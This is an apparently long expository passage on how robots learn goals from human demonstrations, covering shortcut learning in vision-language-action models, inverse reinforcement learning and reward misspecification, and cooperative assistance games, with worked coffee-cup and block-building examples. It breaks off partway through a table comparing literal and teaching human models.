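*Seeing Is Not Reaching* (2026) tested six models for unintended learning by changing the request but not the scene, then recording where the gripper first closed. OpenVLA-OFT and TurboVLA went to the location for the scene's original task in every episode, and SmolVLA did so in 167 of 200. π0, π0-FAST and π0.5 appeared to do much better, going to where the newly requested object had been in training in 197, 191 and 157 of 200 episodes, respectively.

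But the object was still in that place. When the researchers swapped the positions of the requested object and another one, the models other than π0.5 closed the gripper at the requested object's old position in 796 of 800 episodes and never on the object. π0.5 went to the old position in 121 of 200 episodes and reached the moved object in 42, or 28 on a stricter count. So π0 and π0-FAST, and to a lesser extent π0.5, had learned to connect a word with a place on the table, which looks exactly like understanding the word as long as the object stays there.

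Xing, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Shortcut Learning in Generalist Robot Policies*, trace such shortcuts to the way researchers assemble large datasets. Open X-Embodiment, the largest open collection, has more than a million recordings, but they come from many smaller datasets, each made with its own rooms, cameras and tasks. In a simulator, Xing and colleagues told three policies trained on this collection to put a spoon on a towel. All three instead reached for a can of Coke, which robots do only in a different part of the collection.

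For two collections that have nothing in common, they calculate how strongly an irrelevant factor such as the camera angle is tied to a relevant one such as the instruction. On a scale from 0 to 1, the score is 4/(C + 4), where C is the total variety inside the collections, measured in bits. With one camera angle and one instruction in each collection, C = 0 and the score is 1, so the angle predicts the instruction perfectly. With four equally common angles and four equally common instructions in each, C = 8 and the score falls to a third. More variety of this kind never brings the score to zero, because the angle still identifies which collection a recording belongs to unless the collections share something.

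Xing and colleagues tested this on a physical arm. They trained π0 further on two tasks, each filmed from its own camera position, and then swapped the cameras. The robot's success rate was 0.2, and it often did the task that had been filmed from that position in training. After they added recordings of a third object filmed from both positions, success rose to 0.75 and the robot stopped doing the wrong task. Using an image generator to create the missing camera views raised success from 0.2 to 0.55. The experiment was small, with only two original tasks, but it suggests that a few well-chosen recordings can help more than many similar ones.

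Adding variety to the training data can also make a robot generalise worse. In one simulation, a policy trained on two camera angles had some success with new combinations of task and angle. With ten angles, but a different one for each task, success fell to zero because the policy could tell the task from the angle alone.

Newer models do better, though it is hard to say how much of the problem remains. In *π0.7*, Ai, Amin and colleagues (2026) describe a policy that Physical Intelligence released in April 2026 and test it on instructions that contradict its training data. In the recordings, robots put rubbish in the bin and dishes in a tub. When the researchers asked for the reverse, π0.7 did much better than π0.5 and π0.6. In another test, it had to move food from the microwave to the fridge, although all the recordings went the other way. For this it depended on a second model that generated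 pictures of what the scene should look like next.

It is less clear whether π0.7 goes beyond its recordings in other ways. With step-by-step spoken coaching, it loaded a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which Physical Intelligence had collected no demonstrations. The company's announcement, *π0.7* (2026), mentions two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer and others from a public dataset, and calls them quite different from the new task. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* points out that in the public recording an arm opens an air fryer's drawer and puts a bottle in, which is very close to the new task.

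Researchers were still working on the problem in October 2026. *When Listening Becomes Easier* (2026) blocked parts of the attention inside several models to find where the shortcut enters. Visual cues pulled the action towards the wrong task in the early layers, and later layers corrected it to match the instruction in some models but not others. The paper proposes a training method called task scrubbing, which pushes a model to attend to the words.

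### When the demonstrators disagree or do it badly

A robot can also learn its demonstrators' mistakes. When a hundred people record demonstrations, some of them are tired, clumsy or in a hurry, and behaviour cloning trains the robot to copy their recordings as faithfully as the rest.

Suppose half the people carry the cup at 10 centimetres per second and the other half at 30. As with the left and right routes, squared error pulls the policy towards the average, here 20. A diffusion policy can reproduce both speeds, but it will then be slow about half the time. If people spill coffee on one carry in five, an accurate copy will spill it about as often. If some people break a rule by carrying the cup straight over the laptop because they trust their hands, the robot learns to do that too.

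The usual solution is to keep only the best recordings. Ai and colleagues object that this takes a lot of work for each task and throws away useful information, such as what a half-failed grasp looks like. For π0.7 they kept the poor recordings and labelled them:

- Speed is the length of the recording, rounded to the nearest 500 time steps.
- Quality is a score from 1 to 5 that a person gives to the whole recording.
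- A mistake label marks the segments in which something went wrong, such as a failed grasp.

The labels become part of the prompt, next to the instruction. The policy learns the probability of an action given o, ℓ and the labels m, so it can represent both careful and careless ways of doing a task without mixing them up. When the robot runs, the prompt specifies quality 5, no mistakes and a duration shorter than that of about 85% of the recordings of that task. The labels are sometimes left out during training, so the system can compute an action with and without them and then push it further in the direction in which the labels moved it.

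Ai and colleagues tested the labels on folding T-shirts and shorts. They ranked the human demonstrations by quality and speed, then trained separate models on the best 30%, 50% and 80% and on all of them, each with and without labels. With labels, the models kept improving as the data grew, even though its average quality fell. Without labels, adding the weaker demonstrations could make the robot worse. Labels also helped with making espresso and assembling boxes, mostly by increasing successes per hour.

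The company ran these tests itself, and π0.7 learned from robots as well as people. Its training data included runs by earlier models that had improved through reinforcement learning, and it did worse when trained without recordings of robots running by themselves. Still, the comparison in the folding test used only human demonstrations, so it is fairly good evidence that labels make mixed data usable.

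The labels can only reflect what the person scoring the recordings noticed. Someone grading a carry for speed and neatness might well give a 5 to one that passes quickly and steadily over the laptop. Scores are also judgements of behaviour, which plain imitation doesn't use, so π0.7 already uses an element of reward modelling.

### Where the laptop stood

Suppose everyone in the recordings is careful, and the arm has learned to carry the cup around the laptop reliably. What it has learned depends on what varied between the recordings. *CIVIL* (2025) gives a similar example, in which a cup always stands next to a bowl during training. The robot may find the cup by looking for the bowl, which works while the bowl is there but fails once someone removes it.

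If the laptop was always in the middle of the table, at least three rules fit the recordings equally well. They come apart only when the scene changes:

| What the policy learned | Laptop in its usual place | Laptop moved left | No laptop | Tablet in the laptop's place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swing left halfway across | Avoids it | Passes over it | Pointless detour | Avoids it by luck |
| Go around laptops | Avoids it | Avoids it | Straight line | Passes over it |
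| Keep drinks away from electronics | Avoids it | Avoids it | Straight line | Avoids it |

The results on moved objects suggest that the first rule is a real danger, but it is fairly easy to rule out by recording the task with the laptop in many positions and sometimes with no laptop at all. The positions must not correlate with anything else, as the experiment with ten camera angles showed. If the laptop is always on the left in one house and on the right in another, the robot can use the wallpaper to decide which way to swing.

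Moving the laptop around does not distinguish the second rule from the third. That would require recordings with tablets, phones and other electronics, and there will always be some object that nobody thought to include.

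## Can a robot work out the goal behind a demonstration?

If a robot knew why people steer cups around laptops, it could work out that it should steer them around tablets too. **Inverse reinforcement learning** (IRL) tries to infer that reason from demonstrations. It reverses ordinary reinforcement learning by starting with the behaviour and searching for a reward function that would explain it.

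Toussaint (2024), in *Inverse RL*, names two advantages of inferring the reward behind a demonstration instead of copying the behaviour. The robot can use the reward in very different surroundings that call for different behaviour, and it can become better at the task than the demonstrator. Both advantages depend on finding a suitable reward, but many different rewards usually fit the same demonstration.

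### Rewards that fit an expert

Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, posed the problem for an expert who always acts optimally. Call the expert's action in every state a₁. According to The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, they proved that the expert's policy is optimal exactly when, for every other action a,

(P_a₁ − P_a)(I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward of each state, P_a is the table of probabilities of moving from one state to another under action a, I is the identity matrix and γ is the discount factor. The product (I − γP_a₁)⁻¹R gives the value of each state, which is the total discounted reward the expert will collect from there on. The formula means that the expert's action leads, on average, to a state at least as valuable as any other action would. As Oh shows in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, the reward of the current state cancels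 out of the comparison because the expert gets it whatever they do next.

A reward of zero in every state always passes this test, because both sides are then zero. Under that reward, spilling the coffee is as good as delivering it. Ng and Russell therefore added two tie-breakers. One favours rewards under which the expert's action beats the next best by a wide margin, and the other favours small rewards that are zero in most states. These rules pick out one answer, but it may not be the reward the person had in mind.

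### Matching the expert's totals

For larger problems, researchers write the reward as a weighted sum of features, as in the cup example. If μ(π) = E[Φ(τ)] stands for the average feature totals of a policy, its average return is J(π) = θ · μ(π). Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, used this to build an algorithm that takes only one thing from the demonstrations, the expert's average totals. It starts with any policy and then repeats three steps:

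1. Find the weights, with a combined size ‖θ‖ of at most 1, under which the expert beats all the robot's policies so far by the widest margin.
2. Use reinforcement learning to find the best policy for those weights.
3. Add that policy to the list, and stop once the margin is close to zero.

On the table from the first section, the straight route is 1.0 metres long, 0.4 metres of it above the laptop. The short detour is 1.3 metres long and the long detour 2.0 metres, and both avoid the laptop. Suppose the expert takes the short detour and the robot starts with the straight route. The first round gives weights of 0.6 on length and −0.8 on distance above the laptop. This reward favours long routes, so the robot's next policy is to take the long detour. In the second round, the weights become −0.37 and −0.93, which makes the short detour the best route, and the robot matches the expert.

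The final weights make a metre above the laptop 2.5 times as bad as a metre of path. If the person's true ratio was 2, the robot has the wrong reward and the right route. Abbeel and Ng proved that their algorithm gets close to the expert's performance, judged by the expert's own reward, even if it never finds that reward. When the true weights have a size of at most 1,

|J(π*) − J(π̂)| = |θ · (μ(π*) − μ(π̂))| ≤ ‖μ(π*) − μ(π̂)‖

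So if the totals match, the returns match too, whatever the weights are. But this only helps when the robot has the expert's totals, and a robot that matches a slow expert will be just as slow.

### People who usually choose well

Real people don't make the same choice every time. The maximum-entropy method, which Brian Ziebart and colleagues published in 2008, allows for this. It considers every way of assigning probabilities to trajectories that would give the same average feature totals as the demonstrations, and selects the one with the highest entropy, which assumes the least beyond those totals. If the environment has no randomness of its own, the answer has this form:

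P(τ | θ) = exp(θ · Φ(τ)) / Z(θ)

Z(θ) is the sum of the exponentials over all possible trajectories, so that the probabilities add up to 1. The algorithm finds θ by repeatedly moving it in the direction of the demonstrator's average totals minus the model's, until the two match.

Suppose the owner carries 20 cups, taking the short detour 17 times, the straight line twice and the long detour once. The method gives weights of about −4.0 on path length and −8.4 on distance travelled above the laptop. Their ratio, 2.1, measures how much the owner minds distance above the laptop relative to extra length, and their overall size measures how consistently the owner chooses.

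Many researchers separate these two quantities by writing the chance of a trajectory as proportional to exp(βR(τ)). This is the **noisy-rational** model of a person, also called Boltzmann rationality. At β = 0 the person picks at random, and at a very high β they almost always pick the best route. (Another version applies the same rule to single actions, using the reward the person can expect after each one.)

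*Navigate Like a Cabbie* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) tested such a model on more than 100,000 miles of driving by more than 25 taxi drivers. The model predicted a driver's next turn, the rest of a route to a known destination, and the destination from the first part of a trip. Because it learned drivers' preferences for different kinds of road, it could also handle roads absent from the data. The study tested only how well the model predicted human drivers, and did not use it to control a robot.

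Slides from the University of Washington (2020) describe a robot that must hold a cup upright without moving it above electronics, which is almost the same task as the cup example. The reward used about 95 yes-or-no features covering distances to objects, the orientation of the gripper and whether an object was electronic. A feature like the last one would let a reward learned from laptops apply to a tablet, but somebody had to think of including it and label the objects.

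### What one demonstration reveals

The noisy-rational model also lets a robot consider several possible rewards at once. In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Ramachandran and Amir combine the robot's prior beliefs with evidence from the person's actions to calculate a probability for each reward. The table applies this method, with β = 5, to two candidate rewards for the cup, one that counts only length and one that also has a laptop weight of −2.

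| Route | Return, length only | Chance of this route | Return, laptop weight −2 | Chance of this route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight | −1.0 | 81.3% | −1.8 | 7.4% |
| Short detour | −1.3 | 18.1% | −1.3 | 89.9% |
| Long detour | −2.0 | 0.5% | −2.0 | 2.7% |

The robot first gives each candidate a 50% chance, and then the person takes the short detour. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the laptop matters rises to 0.899 / (0.899 + 0.181) = 83%. A second short detour would raise it to 96%. The size of the increase depends on β. A robot that assumes β = 1 reaches only 58% after one demonstration, because under that assumption the person might well have taken the detour by chance, while one that assumes β = 10 reaches 95%.

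The robot can learn just as much from a clumsy demonstration. Suppose the person had taken the long detour instead. That route is unlikely under both candidates, but about five times as likely if the laptop matters, so the robot's belief that it matters again rises to 83%. The expected return is about −1.67 for the straight line, −2.0 for the long detour and −1.3 for the short detour, so the robot takes the short detour, which is 0.7 metres shorter than its teacher's route. A robot trained by behaviour cloning would have learned to take the long detour.

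Here the robot treated the extra 0.7 metres as a mistake, but the person may have kept well clear of the laptop on purpose, in case the cup tipped. A reward with only these two features can't represent that preference, so the robot has to treat the extra distance as noise.

Ge's slides on *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* describe a four-legged robot that learned a reward for where to put its feet from about 20 labelled footsteps on a simple board. Researchers then tested the robot with this reward on terrain held out from training. Footsteps suit the method well because the same features of the ground, such as its slope, matter everywhere.

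### Two rewards that part ways on a new robot

The noisy-rational model mostly rules out the zero reward. Under that reward, the model predicts that the person will take each of the three routes a third of the time, which doesn't fit someone who nearly always takes the short detour. Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that if the model is right and the data are unlimited, every reward that still fits ranks all policies in the same order as the true reward.

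This holds only in the environment where the person gave the demonstrations. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement* (2025) points out that rewards which explain an expert equally well can lead to different behaviour elsewhere. Suppose the arm spills on one in ten trips over the laptop, and the demonstrations show that the person gives each trip over it an average penalty of 0.8, on top of the path length. They may dislike having the cup above the laptop at all, with a penalty of 0.8 per trip, or they may mind only the spills, with a penalty of 8 each.

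Now the owner buys a steadier arm that spills on one trip in a hundred. Under the first explanation, the straight line still has a return of −1.8 and the short detour is better. Under the second, the straight line's return rises to −1.08, which is better than the detour's −1.3. The robot could not learn which explanation is right from any number of demonstrations with the old arm. Skalse and Abate conclude that none of the standard human models can guarantee a reward that works under arbitrary new dynamics (the rules by which actions change the world). Changing the starting position does not cause this problem.

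### Separating what people want from how they err

All of this takes the human model as given. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, ask what happens if the robot has to learn that as well. They divide a person into a reward R and a "planner" p, which turns the reward into behaviour and contains all the person's skills, biases and lapses. The robot sees the resulting policy, π = p(R), and they let it know this policy perfectly. Even so, at least four kinds of explanation fit:

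| Reward | Planner |
|---|---|
| Keep coffee off the laptop | Usually finds a good route |
| Get coffee on the laptop | Does the opposite of what its reward calls for |
| Zero for everything | Produces the same behaviour whatever the reward |
| 1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward |

When several explanations fit equally well, the usual choice is the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces the pair. The second explanation is the first with two minus signs added, so it is about as simple. The last two require little more than the policy, and no explanation can be much simpler than the policy because every explanation has to reproduce it.

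The sensible explanation is probably longer because it has to contain a full account of human bias, including why irrelevant numbers sway what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that it is longer but do not prove it, and their results also assume a reasonable choice of programming language. The claim that a preference for simplicity cannot distinguish a goal from its exact opposite needs less support, since it depends only on those two minus signs.

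A robot that assumes nothing about the planner can't guarantee a low loss. Whatever policy it adopts, some reward that fits the evidence makes its loss at least half the worst possible loss.

### Ways to narrow the choice

In practice, robots that use IRL do not conclude that people want wet laptops, because their designers assume that people are roughly competent. Armstrong and Mindermann call such premises normative assumptions and recommend looking for the smallest sufficient set. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so they must already share some of these assumptions. One candidate, noisy rationality, is too strong because it treats every mistake as random, and many human mistakes are systematic.

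Varied environments help with a different part of the problem. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved that, for a model closely related to the noisy-rational one, demonstrations in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, determine the reward up to a constant. In the cup example, taking the short detour shows only that the laptop weight is below −0.75. If books block the short detour and the owner takes the long one, that shows the weight is below −2.5. But more tables will never rule out an owner who wants to ruin the laptop and always acts against that goal, because the two minus signs cancel on every table.

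Other kinds of feedback can give evidence about the planner itself. An owner who carries a cup straight over the laptop might say afterwards that it was a slip, or prefer the detour when shown recordings of both routes. To interpret such corrections and comparisons, the robot also needs a model of how people give them, and a later section gives one formula that covers them all. People's accounts of themselves are also unstable, and Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that even the order of questions changes how people judge their own values. Still, a robot that is allowed to assume people usually mean what they say has a reason to reject the reversed goal, which it would not have from behaviour alone.

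### How far a wrong human model can mislead

Any human model simple enough to use will be partly wrong. Skalse and Abate (2022) found that the noisy-rational model is robust to many kinds of error, while the model in which people always act optimally is robust to none. With the noisy-rational model, the inferred reward leads to the right behaviour in the same environment as long as the person's most frequent action in each situation is the best one, whatever the pattern of mistakes.

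But the inferred reward may still give things the wrong weight, and the error shows up in new situations. Suppose two of the 20 carries went straight over the laptop because the owner was on the phone. The noisy-rational model uses them as evidence about the laptop, which gives the ratio of 2.1. On the usual table, the robot still takes the short detour. With books in the way, it would avoid the laptop only if the ratio were above 2.5, so it carries the coffee over the laptop, which the owner would never knowingly do.

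The 2022 paper left open how much harm small errors could do, but presumed that a slightly wrong discount factor would do only slight harm. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, showed that this is wrong in the worst case. They measured the distance between two rewards from 0, where the rewards rank all policies identically, to 1, where they rank them in opposite orders. At around 0.5, the rewards are almost unrelated.

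| What the noisy-rational model has wrong | Best guarantee on the distance from the true reward |
|---|---|
| How noisy the person is (β) | 0 |
| The discount factor, by any amount | No better than 0.5 |
| The dynamics, by any amount | No better than 0.5 |
| The person's policy, by any amount | 1, which is no guarantee |

A wrong β does no lasting harm because it only rescales the reward. It changes how quickly the robot updates its beliefs, as in the cup example, but with unlimited data the robot still learns the correct ranking.

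A robot can infer the wrong reward if it is slightly wrong about a person's discount factor. Suppose the direct route is worth 0, while a detour gives a reward of −98.5 at the first step and 100 at the second. Someone with a discount factor of 0.98 values the detour at −98.5 + 98 = −0.5 and goes direct. With a discount factor of 0.99, the detour would be worth +0.5. A robot that sees the person go direct and assumes 0.99 will therefore infer a reward that makes the detour worth less than 0, even though the person's real reward makes it worth more than 0 at 0.99. Estimates of how people discount the future vary widely, so an error of 0.01 would be small.

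The result about the person's policy comes from rewards that barely affect what people do. Someone who slightly prefers one route makes almost the same choices as someone who slightly prefers the other. Requiring rewards to have a minimum size doesn't help, because a reward can be large in ways that don't affect the ranking.

These are worst cases, and a single awkward pair of rewards is enough to rule out a guarantee. The discount example needs a large penalty and a large bonus that nearly cancel, which cannot occur in a reward made up of two small penalties, for length and distance above the laptop. Skalse and Abate suggest restricting the possible rewards in this way, but warn that the true reward must be among those that remain. This is hard to ensure in a kitchen, where a short list of features will probably omit something the owner cares about. A neural network flexible enough to include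 it may also represent the awkward rewards. The theorems do not show how often real data lead a robot to such a reward. Skalse and Abate advise using IRL cautiously and examining the reward it produces.

### From what people do to what they ought to want

Even a robot that inferred perfectly would learn only what the person is in fact pursuing. An owner may carry coffee over laptops every day out of habit, and a robot that correctly infers that the owner gives laptops zero weight would carry coffee over a guest's computer too. The philosopher David Hume observed that facts alone don't imply what anyone ought to do. Spizzirri (2026) argues in *The Specification Trap* that this undermines every method that learns values from behaviour. The recorded data are the same whether a choice expresses a deep commitment, a passing whim, conformity or a misunderstanding, so more recordings of the same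 sort don't settle which it was.

The best answer is that designers can state the norm openly instead of deriving it from the data. They could specify, for example, that the robot should treat people's belongings as their owners would want on reflection, and use demonstrations to fill in the details. Spizzirri considers a version of this reply in which the designer assumes that the person has a reward function. The robot then estimates that function through interaction, as in the assistance games of the next section. He objects that this only moves the gap, because the assumption is itself a judgement about values. He also thinks the assumption is false because, on Isaiah Berlin's view, values such as liberty and equality have no common scale.

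The first half of that objection is correct, and it agrees with Armstrong and Mindermann, who also trace their result to Hume. But moving the gap is useful, because people can dispute and change a written norm, but not one that a robot has silently learned from habits. The second half depends on whether Berlin was right and whether the task involves values of that kind. It doesn't seem hard to weigh thirty centimetres of extra path against the risk to a laptop.

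Spizzirri accepts that a fixed specification is often adequate for a bounded tool that people monitor from outside, and a coffee-carrying arm can be such a tool. His objection is stronger for robots with wider duties. A robot that helps care for an older person may have to weigh the person's safety against their wish to do things alone, and recordings of what carers usually do would not show how the robot should balance the two.

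## What changes when the robot treats the person as a partner who knows the goal?

Inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if no robot were watching. But an owner who wants the robot to learn about the laptop might carry the cup around it in an exaggerated arc, which is a less efficient way to deliver coffee but makes the lesson clearer. A robot that expects an ordinary delivery would attribute the extra distance to clumsiness. In an **assistance game**, the person can choose actions that help the robot understand the goal, and the robot can take that intention into account when interpreting them.

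### One reward that only the person can see

*A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014) describes an assistant that sees everything about the world except the person's goal, such as which dish they want to cook. The person follows a fixed policy, which need not be a good one, and the assistant treats them as part of the environment. It watches what they do, updates its estimate of the goal and looks for a way to help. The assistant substantially reduced people's work in two simple computer games and in a program that offered shortcuts to folders.

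Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, made the person a second player, who can plan around what the robot will learn. Their game consists of:

- states s, such as the positions of the arm, the cup and the laptop
- two sets of actions, aᴴ for the person and aᴿ for the robot
- the probability P(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) of each next state, given both actions
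- a set Θ of possible goals θ, such as different weights on distance above the laptop
- one reward function r(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ), which gives both players the same reward
- a prior P₀(s₀, θ) over starting states and goals, which both players know
- a discount factor γ

Chance draws s₀ and θ at the start, and only the person sees θ. At every step both players see the state, act, and see what the other did. The person's policy πᴴ can depend on θ, but the robot's policy πᴿ can depend only on what the robot has observed. The best pair of policies maximises

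J(πᴴ, πᴿ) = E[Σ γᵗ r(sₜ, aₜᴴ, aₜᴿ; θ)]

In the game, the robot earns reward when the person does, but it does not copy the person's desires. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that people's behaviour in the morning often shows a desire for coffee, and nobody wants a robot that wants coffee. The person teaches and the robot learns only when doing so raises the shared reward, because the rules require neither. A robot that is unsure of θ may also have a reason to let the person correct it or switch it off, which the next section examines.

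### Giving up a little reward to be understood

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that a person in such a game should sometimes act differently from an expert working alone. In their example, a paperclip is worth θ to the person and a staple is worth 1 − θ, with every θ between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. The person makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each.

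Suppose θ = 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. A lone expert would make two staples. The robot learns from this only that θ is below 0.5. Its best policy is to act on 0.25, the average of the remaining values, so it makes 90 staples.

| The person makes | Worth | The robot's estimate of θ | The robot makes | Worth | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two staples | 1.02 | 0.25 | 90 staples | 45.9 | 46.92 |
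| One of each | 1.00 | 0.5 | 50 of each | 50.0 | 51.00 |

The person gives up 0.02 by making one of each, and gains 4.1. In the best pair of policies, the person makes one of each whenever θ lies between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55), while a lone expert would do so only when θ is exactly 0.5. The robot in the table is designed to learn from a lone expert's demonstrations, but even it can do better when the person does not give them.

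A NeurIPS reviewer asked whether the result arises only because the person and the robot have different actions available. The paper's experiment suggests it doesn't, because the person steers the same simulated robot that later acts alone. The robot moves on a grid where some areas are worth more than others. In the first half of the game, it watches the demonstration and infers a reward with the maximum-entropy method. In the second half, it starts from a random place and collects as much reward as it can.

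The researchers compared two simulated demonstrators. The expert maximised its own reward, which in the paper's illustration meant going straight to the best area and staying there. The robot learned where that area was and little else. The instructive demonstrator chose the trajectory τ that maximised

θ · Φ(τ) − η‖Φ_θ − Φ(τ)‖²

Φ(τ) is the list of feature totals along the trajectory, Φ_θ is the list the robot would expect from someone with goal θ, and η sets how much reward the demonstrator gives up for clarity. This demonstrator visited both valuable areas. Across 500 random rewards, with 3 features and with 10, the robot inferred a more accurate reward from the instructive demonstrations and lost less reward when acting on it.

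The robot also did best with a middling value of β, the previous section's term for how consistent it assumes the person to be. If it assumes that people act almost at random, it learns nothing from them. If it assumes they are nearly perfect, many different rewards predict the same path, so the demonstrator cannot show which one is right. No real people took part, and the instructive demonstrator knew how the robot learned, which most owners would not.

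### When doing nothing is a message

In the grid experiment, only the demonstrator adapts. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018) works out what happens when the robot adapts too. In its example, a person and a robot cook together, each adding one ingredient or nothing at every step. A sandwich takes one meat and two bread, and a soup takes one meat, one bread and two tomatoes. The robot does not know which dish the person wants, and the pair scores only if they finish that dish.

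The robot starts with meat, which both recipes need. A lone cook who wants soup might begin with any ingredient, and one who wants a sandwich might begin with meat or bread, so if the person adds bread, the robot still can't be sure which recipe they want. In the best joint solution, a person who wants soup adds tomatoes, and a person who wants a sandwich does nothing. Waiting would waste a lone cook's time, but here the robot can infer from it that the person wants a sandwich, because someone who wanted soup would have added tomatoes.

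In tests with three ingredients and varying numbers of recipes, the pair that reasoned this way always made the right dish, while a pair based on ordinary inverse reinforcement learning failed up to half the time. But the advantage depends on how the person behaves. In another test with four recipes, robots trained for the game succeeded more than 90% of the time with simulated people who taught, about 70% with those who chose well but did not teach, and about 40% with those who did neither. Malik and colleagues also ran a small pilot study, which they call very preliminary, and found some signs that real people teach when they work with a robot.

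### What an exact solution costs

Games in which two players hold different information are extremely hard to solve in general. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues showed that assistance games are easier, because the only private information is θ, which never changes. One can replace the two players with a single planner who doesn't know θ and decides in advance what each player will do. This turns the game into a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), the standard model for planning when part of the state is hidden. The robot only has to track the visible state and its belief about θ, meaning the probability it gives to each goal.

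The planner still has a huge number of options. At every step it has to choose an action for the robot and a rule that gives the person's action for every possible goal, such as "tomatoes if you want soup, nothing if you want a sandwich". With |Aᴴ| actions for the person, |Aᴿ| for the robot and |Θ| goals, there are |Aᴴ|^|Θ| · |Aᴿ| combinations.

Malik and colleagues found a way to avoid the search over rules. Since the person knows the goal and everything else about the game, the computer can take a plan for the robot and directly calculate how the person would respond under each goal. The computer then has to choose only among the |Aᴿ| robot actions, and the answer is still optimal. The method also works for people who choose noisily, as long as the computer has an accurate model of how their choices depend on the value of each action. The table gives solving times for cooking games with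 two ingredients.

| Recipes | Combinations per step | Standard method | Malik and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 27 | 4.4 seconds | 0.07 seconds |
| 3 | 81 | 395 seconds | 0.11 seconds |
| 4 | 243 | Ran out of memory | 0.16 seconds |
| 6 | 2,187 | Ran out of memory | 0.31 seconds |

Planning over beliefs still takes a lot of computation. Fern and colleagues had already proved that their simpler problem, in which the person follows a fixed policy, is PSPACE-complete, which almost certainly rules out a method that is fast in every case. The problem is this hard even if the world itself contains no randomness, because the person's behaviour can be random.

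The hard cases in that proof are unusual ones in which the person's actions reveal almost nothing about the goal until it is too late to help. Fern and colleagues also studied an easier kind of problem, in which the person is competent alone and can ignore unhelpful offers without penalty. In these problems, an assistant that looks only one step ahead does nearly as well as one that knows the goal. On average, the one-step assistant misses no more chances to help than the entropy of the goals, so at most three when there are eight equally likely goals.

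For larger games, researchers settle for approximate solutions. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained a neural network to help with building in the video game Minecraft, a task with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A later section compares AssistanceZero with other approaches.

### Building the wrong shape whatever the person does

*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fisac, July 2026) gives a small example of what a robot loses by assuming that the person acts as a lone expert. A person and a robot are building a shape out of four blocks, two of which are already stacked. The person adds the third block and the robot adds the fourth. Each correct block earns 1 point and each wrong block loses 1.

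The person wants a low shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side. The robot thinks they may want a tall one, which needs one block at the side and one on top. It gives the low shape a prior probability of b.

A lone expert who wants the low shape must put the third block at the side. One who wants the tall shape can place either block first, so they choose the side half the time. When the robot sees a block go to the side, Bayes' rule gives the low shape a probability of

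b / (b + ½(1 − b)) = 2b / (1 + b)

With b = 0.2, the robot can assign the low shape a probability of at most 1/3, even if it assumes that the person never makes a mistake. It therefore expects 2 × 2/3 = 1.33 points from putting its own block on top and 2 × 1/3 = 0.67 from putting it at the side. It puts the block on top and completes the tall shape.

The person's only other move is to put the third block on top. The robot then concludes that they want the tall shape and adds its block at the side, which again completes the tall shape. Whenever b is below 1/3, a person who wants the low shape can't get it.

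### Reading the same move as teaching

The limit disappears if the robot assumes that the person chose the move with the robot's reaction in mind. Lazarski and Fisac build up to this from the lone expert, adding first a slightly random robot that expects a lone expert, then a person who plans around that robot. The real robot interprets moves as coming from that person.

The table shows how the person values each move when b = 0.2, assuming they have in mind a robot that follows the noisy-rational rule with β = 1. That robot adds a block at the side 34% of the time after the person puts one there, and adds a block on top 12% of the time after the person puts one on top.

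| The person wants | Expected points if they choose the side | Expected points if they choose the top |
|---|---|---|
| The low shape | 0.68 | −0.24 |
| The tall shape | 1.32 | 1.76 |

Each goal now has its own best move. A lone expert who wanted the tall shape could equally well place the block on top or at the side, but a person who thinks about the robot's reaction prefers the top, because the robot might misunderstand a block at the side. A robot that takes this into account treats a block at the side as a sign that the person wants the low shape. If people always choose the better move, the robot's belief in the low shape rises to 100%, whatever its prior. If they follow the noisy-rational rule, it reaches 71% with β = 5 and 95% with β = 10.

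The imagined robot must be slightly random. If it always took the action it thought best, it would build the tall shape after either move. The person would have no reason to prefer one move to the other, and the real robot could learn nothing from their choice. When the imagined robot is only very slightly random, the preference is tiny, and the real robot can rely on it only if people are extremely consistent.

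Lazarski and Fisac proved that one such round of reasoning gives an optimal solution for games they call action-separable, which meet two conditions. First, every goal must have best teaching moves that are not best for any other goal. Second, after any of these moves, the pair must still be able to score as much as if the robot had known the goal from the start. The work needed to find the solution is then proportional to |Θ| · |Aᴴ| · |Aᴿ|, or eight combinations for the blocks.

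Many useful games don't meet these conditions. In the office example, the person gave up 0.02 to teach the robot, and had only three moves for infinitely many values of θ. A game with more goals than distinguishable moves cannot be action-separable. A push on a robot's arm that could mean "avoid the laptop", "go slower" or "keep the cup level" would narrow down the goal without identifying it, and Lazarski and Fisac leave such cases to future work.

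### What if the person isn't teaching?

A robot that expects teaching can read too much into an ordinary action. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, asked which mistake is worse, expecting teaching from someone who isn't teaching or failing to notice it in someone who is. The block example can show both. Suppose that 20% of people want the low shape, and that the robot's prior of 0.2 is therefore right. These are the shares of people who get the shape they want:

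| | The person teaches | The person acts as a lone expert |
|---|---|---|
| The robot expects teaching | 100% | 60% |
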